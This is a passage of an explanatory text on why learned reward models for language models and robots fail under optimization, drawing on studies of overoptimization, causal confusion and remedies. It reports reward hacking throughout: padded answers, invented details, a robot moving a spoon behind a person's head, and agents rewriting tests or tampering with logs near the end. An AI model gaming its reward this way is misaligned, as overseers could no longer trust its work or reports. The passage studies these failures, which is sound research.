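This is the logit rule with two options. If one answer scores 1 unit more than the other, people should pick it 73% of the time, as our driver did with the motorway. Training adjusts the network to minimize the sum of −log P over all comparisons, where P is the probability the network gave to the answer the person picked. A comparison adds 0.31 to the sum if P is 73% and 1.31 if P is 27%.

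The formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, note that the scores can therefore shift by any function of the prompt without affecting the fit, such as adding 5 to the score of every answer to a cooking prompt. This ambiguity is harmless in training because the language model doesn't choose its prompts. It would matter only if someone compared scores across prompts, perhaps to find which subjects the model handles badly.

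Here the prompt is the state, the whole answer is a single action, and the episode then ends. With no later state to carry a potential, potential shaping is not the main worry here either. There is also no transition law to change, but the prompts people send and the answers the reward model has to score can change.

### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar answers

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) calls these two changes *prompt shift* and *response shift*. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues measured them separately in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023). They took a reward model trained on English summaries and translated the prompts, the answers or both into French, Spanish and German. The last column gives the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

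| Prompts | Answers | Accuracy | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5 points |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8 points |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0 points |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8 points |

Translating the prompts reduced the model's advantage over guessing, which would score 50%, by about a tenth, and translating the answers reduced it by about three tenths. LeVine and colleagues also garbled the text by randomly inserting, deleting and replacing words. When they garbled the answers slightly, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model was most overconfident about answers that were only a little unfamiliar.

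This evidence covers one small reward model from 2023, and translation is a mild kind of shift because it doesn't select for answers that the model overrates. Training a language model does select for them, because it keeps whatever changes raise the score, whether they improve the answer or exploit an error in the reward model. The developers therefore cause the response shift themselves, and push it towards the answers that the reward model overrates most.

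### Length and confident tone

Suppose readers care only about how many useful facts an answer contains, and the original language model always spends about 20 words on each fact. A reward model that divides the word count by 20 will rank any two of its answers as readers would. The language model then trains on this score and learns to pad its answers. A 400-word answer with 5 facts now scores 20, while a better 200-word answer with 10 facts scores 10.

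The link between length and quality came from how the old language model wrote. Like Haavelmo's curve relating a car's gas pedal to its speed, it was accurate only as long as the mechanism behind it stayed the same. Readers' tastes did not change, but the reward model had learned a reduced-form relation instead of those tastes.

More data of the same kind won't separate two features that always occur together. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example that answers on professional topics may always have a formal tone. They also point out that people often judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves. If doctors ask the specialised questions and also like jargon, the reward model may learn to favour jargon in answers to specialised questions, whoever asks them.

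Some errors in a reward model are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that scores every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring answer still selects the best one. An error does damage when it is larger for the kinds of answer that training favours.

Correcting for one known correlate doesn't remove the others. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, but that correcting for length did not stop quality from falling under heavy training and may have worsened the decline.

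Tone can mislead in the same way. *Better Call Reward* (2026) compares a legal model before and after training on an imperfect reward. After training, its answers had more citations and legal jargon and were 86 words longer on average, but its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. Its answers to 141 questions changed from right to wrong, and only 4 changed from wrong to right.

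### High accuracy and bad behaviour

Developers usually check a reward model by measuring its accuracy on comparisons held out of training. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed that developers can learn little from this check. For each of three simulated robot tasks, they fitted a reward to 52,326 comparisons generated from a known true reward. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

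| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, almost every recorded attempt brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The learned reward therefore rose as the spoon moved in that direction and kept rising after it passed the mouth, so the robot learned to move the spoon behind the person's head. This is *causal confusion*, in which a learner mistakes something that accompanies success for its cause. The robot's training had worked, since the learned reward scored the bad feeding policy at 277 and the good one at only 124.

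Removing irrelevant measurements from the robot's input helped a great deal in the reaching task. But higher accuracy on held-out comparisons did not reliably lead to better behaviour, and sometimes went with worse.

Fluri and co-authors (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, proved that low error on the training data does not guarantee good behaviour after optimization. For example, suppose a reward model is exactly right except for one answer in 10,000, which it overrates by 10 units, so its average error is 0.001. Someone who draws 10,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score has a 63% chance of drawing at least one overrated answer, and if they do, they will probably keep it. Reinforcement learning can teach the language model to write such answers every time.

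### Over-optimization from 2022 to 2026

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton designed the standard experiment on this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because asking people to rate every answer would be too expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained a smaller "proxy" reward model on the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers, and trained the language model to score well on the proxy. They could then measure how the language model's answers scored on the gold model.

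They measured how far training had moved the language model using the *KL divergence*, the average of log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] over the new model's answers, where π is the new model and π₀ is the original. It is zero if nothing has changed. Picking the best of n answers gives a divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 4.5 for n = 256.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score under reinforcement learning was close to

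R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where a and b depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data. By this formula, the language model has lost its whole gain once d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak. The 2024 work on direct alignment found that the same formula fits methods that train a language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward model's score, based on how far the language model has diverged from its starting point. The penalty limits this divergence but doesn't make the reward model more accurate at a given divergence. In the 2022 experiments, it didn't measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence.

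The gold score doesn't always fall after its peak. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models (1 to 2 billion parameters) with a standard penalty, and the gold score levelled off. By the end, however, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in the gold score.

Wang and colleagues compared two reward models, one built on the Qwen language model and one on Llama. Both had learned from comparisons in the same pool, and both predicted 79.8% of held-out comparisons correctly. The researchers then asked the language models trained with these reward models ordinary factual questions, as well as questions about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist.

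| Language model | Reward model | Correct | No answer | Invents details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None yet | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None yet | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Neither reward model could check facts. One gave high scores to confident detail, so the language models, which had already invented many details, invented more. The other gave high scores to answers that seemed diligent, and the language models learned to explain how to look something up instead of answering. Accuracy on held-out comparisons did not reveal this difference. Two rewards that fitted the old choices equally well led to opposite behaviour, as in the theorems on single environments, but here the cause was new answers rather than a new transition law.

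Wang and colleagues also found that both reward models scored answers about the same whether or not they repeated a user's mistake, although the gold scores of answers that repeated it were 0.4 to 1.4 standard deviations lower. Training did not make the language models noticeably more agreeable. A blind spot in the reward model persists but does not grow if exploiting it earns no extra reward.

More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified model the best achievable gain grows roughly as

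√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence. Choosing an answer is then like picking the largest of many random draws from a bell curve, and the largest draw grows very slowly with the number of draws. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 41%. The formula also says how far to train: once K exceeds log M, further divergence brings no further gain and risks over-optimization.

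In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, this law accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold score. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well (99.0% against 99.2% in the main test), so the exact shape is uncertain. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root.

Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, prove a more encouraging theorem for the case where the answers don't shift. The original model writes several candidates, each either good or bad, and the learner only has to pick a good one. If at least a tenth of the model's answers are good, about 46 candidates are enough to include a good one 99% of the time. They characterise exactly which classes of reward a learner can learn from finite data well enough to pick a good answer. The guarantee requires the test answers to come from the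 same model as the training answers, and reinforcement learning breaks that condition by changing the model.

### What each remedy assumes will stay fixed

One group of remedies tries to teach the reward model which features cause quality. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) use a language model to list the attributes that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and to rewrite an answer so that one attribute gets better or worse. The reward model learns to score the better version higher. It also learns to give two answers the same score when they are paired with an unrelated question. If the reward model had been scoring answers higher for length alone, these ties would train it to stop.

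Srivastava and colleagues explicitly assume that the relation between the causal attributes and quality would stay the same if the judges or the model writing the answers changed, while other correlations might not. Haavelmo would call such a relation autonomous. The method also depends on the language model listing the right attributes and changing one without disturbing the others. The method raised average accuracy on a standard benchmark by up to 5.4%.

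When a reward model becomes more accurate, the language models trained with it can improve by a smaller amount. The method in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reached 85.6% accuracy on unfamiliar mathematics comparisons, 2.6% ahead of the next-best method, but language models trained with it got only 1.1% more of the final answers right on unfamiliar problems.

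Reward models can also learn from people's reasons for their preferences. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) trained a robot's reward model on comparisons with stated reasons. When the researchers swapped the background colours that had accompanied success, the model still predicted 79% of comparisons correctly in one task and 90% in another. The method assumes that people give their real reasons and mention everything that matters.

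Collecting new comparisons after each round of training requires less knowledge about causes. People compare answers from the updated language model, and the reward model learns from those comparisons too. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds, using a gold model to score the answers. Under heavy training, the gold score fell below zero in the first round but stayed positive in the fourth. The best results came from keeping all the old comparisons and restarting the language model from its original state each round, because an over-optimized model was hard to repair. Progress slowed after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained.

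Collecting new human judgments on a language model's new answers is like observing people in a second environment. It assumes that people's standards stay the same and that they can judge the new answers as well as the old ones. A gold model, which stands in for human judges in experiments, meets both assumptions by construction, because its standards are fixed and whatever it scores highly counts as good. Real readers may rate a confident fabrication as highly as the reward model does, and their new judgments would then confirm the error. Experiments with gold models can't measure this risk.

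Developers can also use the better judgements during training. Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy score with the gold score for a random sample of answers and added a penalty for answers that the proxy had greatly overrated. When no answers received gold scores, independent judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 66.6% of the time. Using gold scores for 2% of answers with a heavy penalty raised this only to 67.2%, while using them for 20% with a penalty one-tenth as large raised it to 71.4%.

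Ensemble methods train several reward models and use their average or lowest score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed them for language models. They need no new judgements, but they assume that the models make different mistakes. This assumption held on McKinney and colleagues' grid, where averaging five networks fixed the problem. The mistakes of the Qwen and Llama reward models were too similar, since both ignored facts. Using the lower of their two scores produced longer answers and reduced the win rate to 61.4%, below the result with no remedy.

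Caution about the reward can also reduce performance. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a standard method of training against the worst plausible reward reached a lower peak gold score than ordinary training did.

Written principles replace the single score with a list of criteria, which another language model checks one by one. A person can read the list and notice, for example, that it includes "well organised" but omits "true". But the model that checks the criteria during training (the training judge) can still apply them badly, and a criterion may only correlate with quality. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical criteria and had a stronger judge grade it on a separate set of medical questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at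 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same answers climbed to 72%.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick always earns a reward. On science questions, the average score late in training was 57.4% when they dropped about half of the criteria and 50.4% when they dropped none. The score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with the remedy, compared with 21.5 points without it. Dropping criteria also can't add a standard that the list leaves out.

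### Agents and means treated as ends

A language model that works as an agent takes many steps, such as searching, editing files and running programs. Each step affects what the model can do next, so the transition law matters again. People who judge the steps may also be judging the results those steps usually lead to.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste, or she may dislike it and eat them for her health. An assistant that can't tell which reason is hers may cook more vegetables when it should look for a healthier ice cream.

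Marklund and colleagues' main example has three states. An agent that tries to leave the *common* state might succeed once in 15 steps on average. It then reaches the *means* state, where it can stay or move on to the *end* state, which always leads back to the common state. They judge a policy by its average reward per step, so the value of a state here is the extra reward that follows from being there instead of in the common state.

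| State | True reward | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 16.8 |
| End | 20 | 18.9 |

The best policy is to keep moving. A full cycle takes 17 steps on average and earns 19 units, or about 1.1 per step. But if the learned reward equals the value, staying at the means earns 16.8 per step, while completing the cycle earns about 2.1. The agent therefore stays at the means forever and collects a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

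With these numbers, a learned reward that is 87% true reward and 13% value is enough to make the agent stay. Marklund and colleagues proved that any fixed share of value, however small, has this effect if the end is rewarding enough and the common state is hard enough to leave.

Their second theorem shows how ordinary reward learning can produce the mistake. Suppose people compare two moves from the same state and take into account the rewards they expect later, but the standard method assumes they judge only the immediate rewards. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the method learns the value function exactly, up to a constant, and treats it as the reward.

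This error resembles potential shaping without the subtraction, so the agent collects the bonus for a promising state again at every step it spends there. If people instead judged how good each action was compared with the best one available, the learned reward would leave the best policy unchanged. Marklund and colleagues cite Knox and colleagues (2024), who showed this but also found that agents trained on approximations of such a reward did poorly.

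The theorem about small mistakes covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues concede that real learned rewards are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value. They expect problems when the goal is hard to revisit and a promising but unrewarding state is easy to revisit. An earlier experiment with learned rewards for Atari games fits this description. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

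They also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. Good therapists ask a patient to resist the urge for a minute, then for longer and longer. A reward learned from their transcripts might give credit for each short success. Because a cured patient would stop coming, the therapist with the highest score would keep assigning one-minute exercises. By the same logic, an agent that earns reward for steps towards shutting itself down might keep taking such steps without ever finishing.

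In these examples the agent goes wrong even if the environment stays the same. A new environment adds a second problem, because people's judgements of value depend on their beliefs about the old transition law. Suppose judges have watched coding agents find many bugs by running a project's tests, and therefore score that step highly. In a project whose tests check nothing, running them finds no bugs, but the learned reward for doing so is as high as before. The traveller's learned reward for setting out along the closed path failed in the same way.

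An agent may also be able to change the transition law. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists a separate class of failure in which agents rewrite tests, tamper with logs or exploit flaws in their tools. A passing test is evidence of working code only while the agent can't edit the test. An agent that talks with the same person for weeks may also change that person's preferences (section 7).

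New comparisons can help with agents if people see what happened after each step, not only how promising it looked. A developer could also test a trained agent by moving it to a project where a familiar step is no longer useful, much as Fu and colleagues moved the wall in their maze. The over-optimization experiments with language models include no such test because each episode ends with a single answer.
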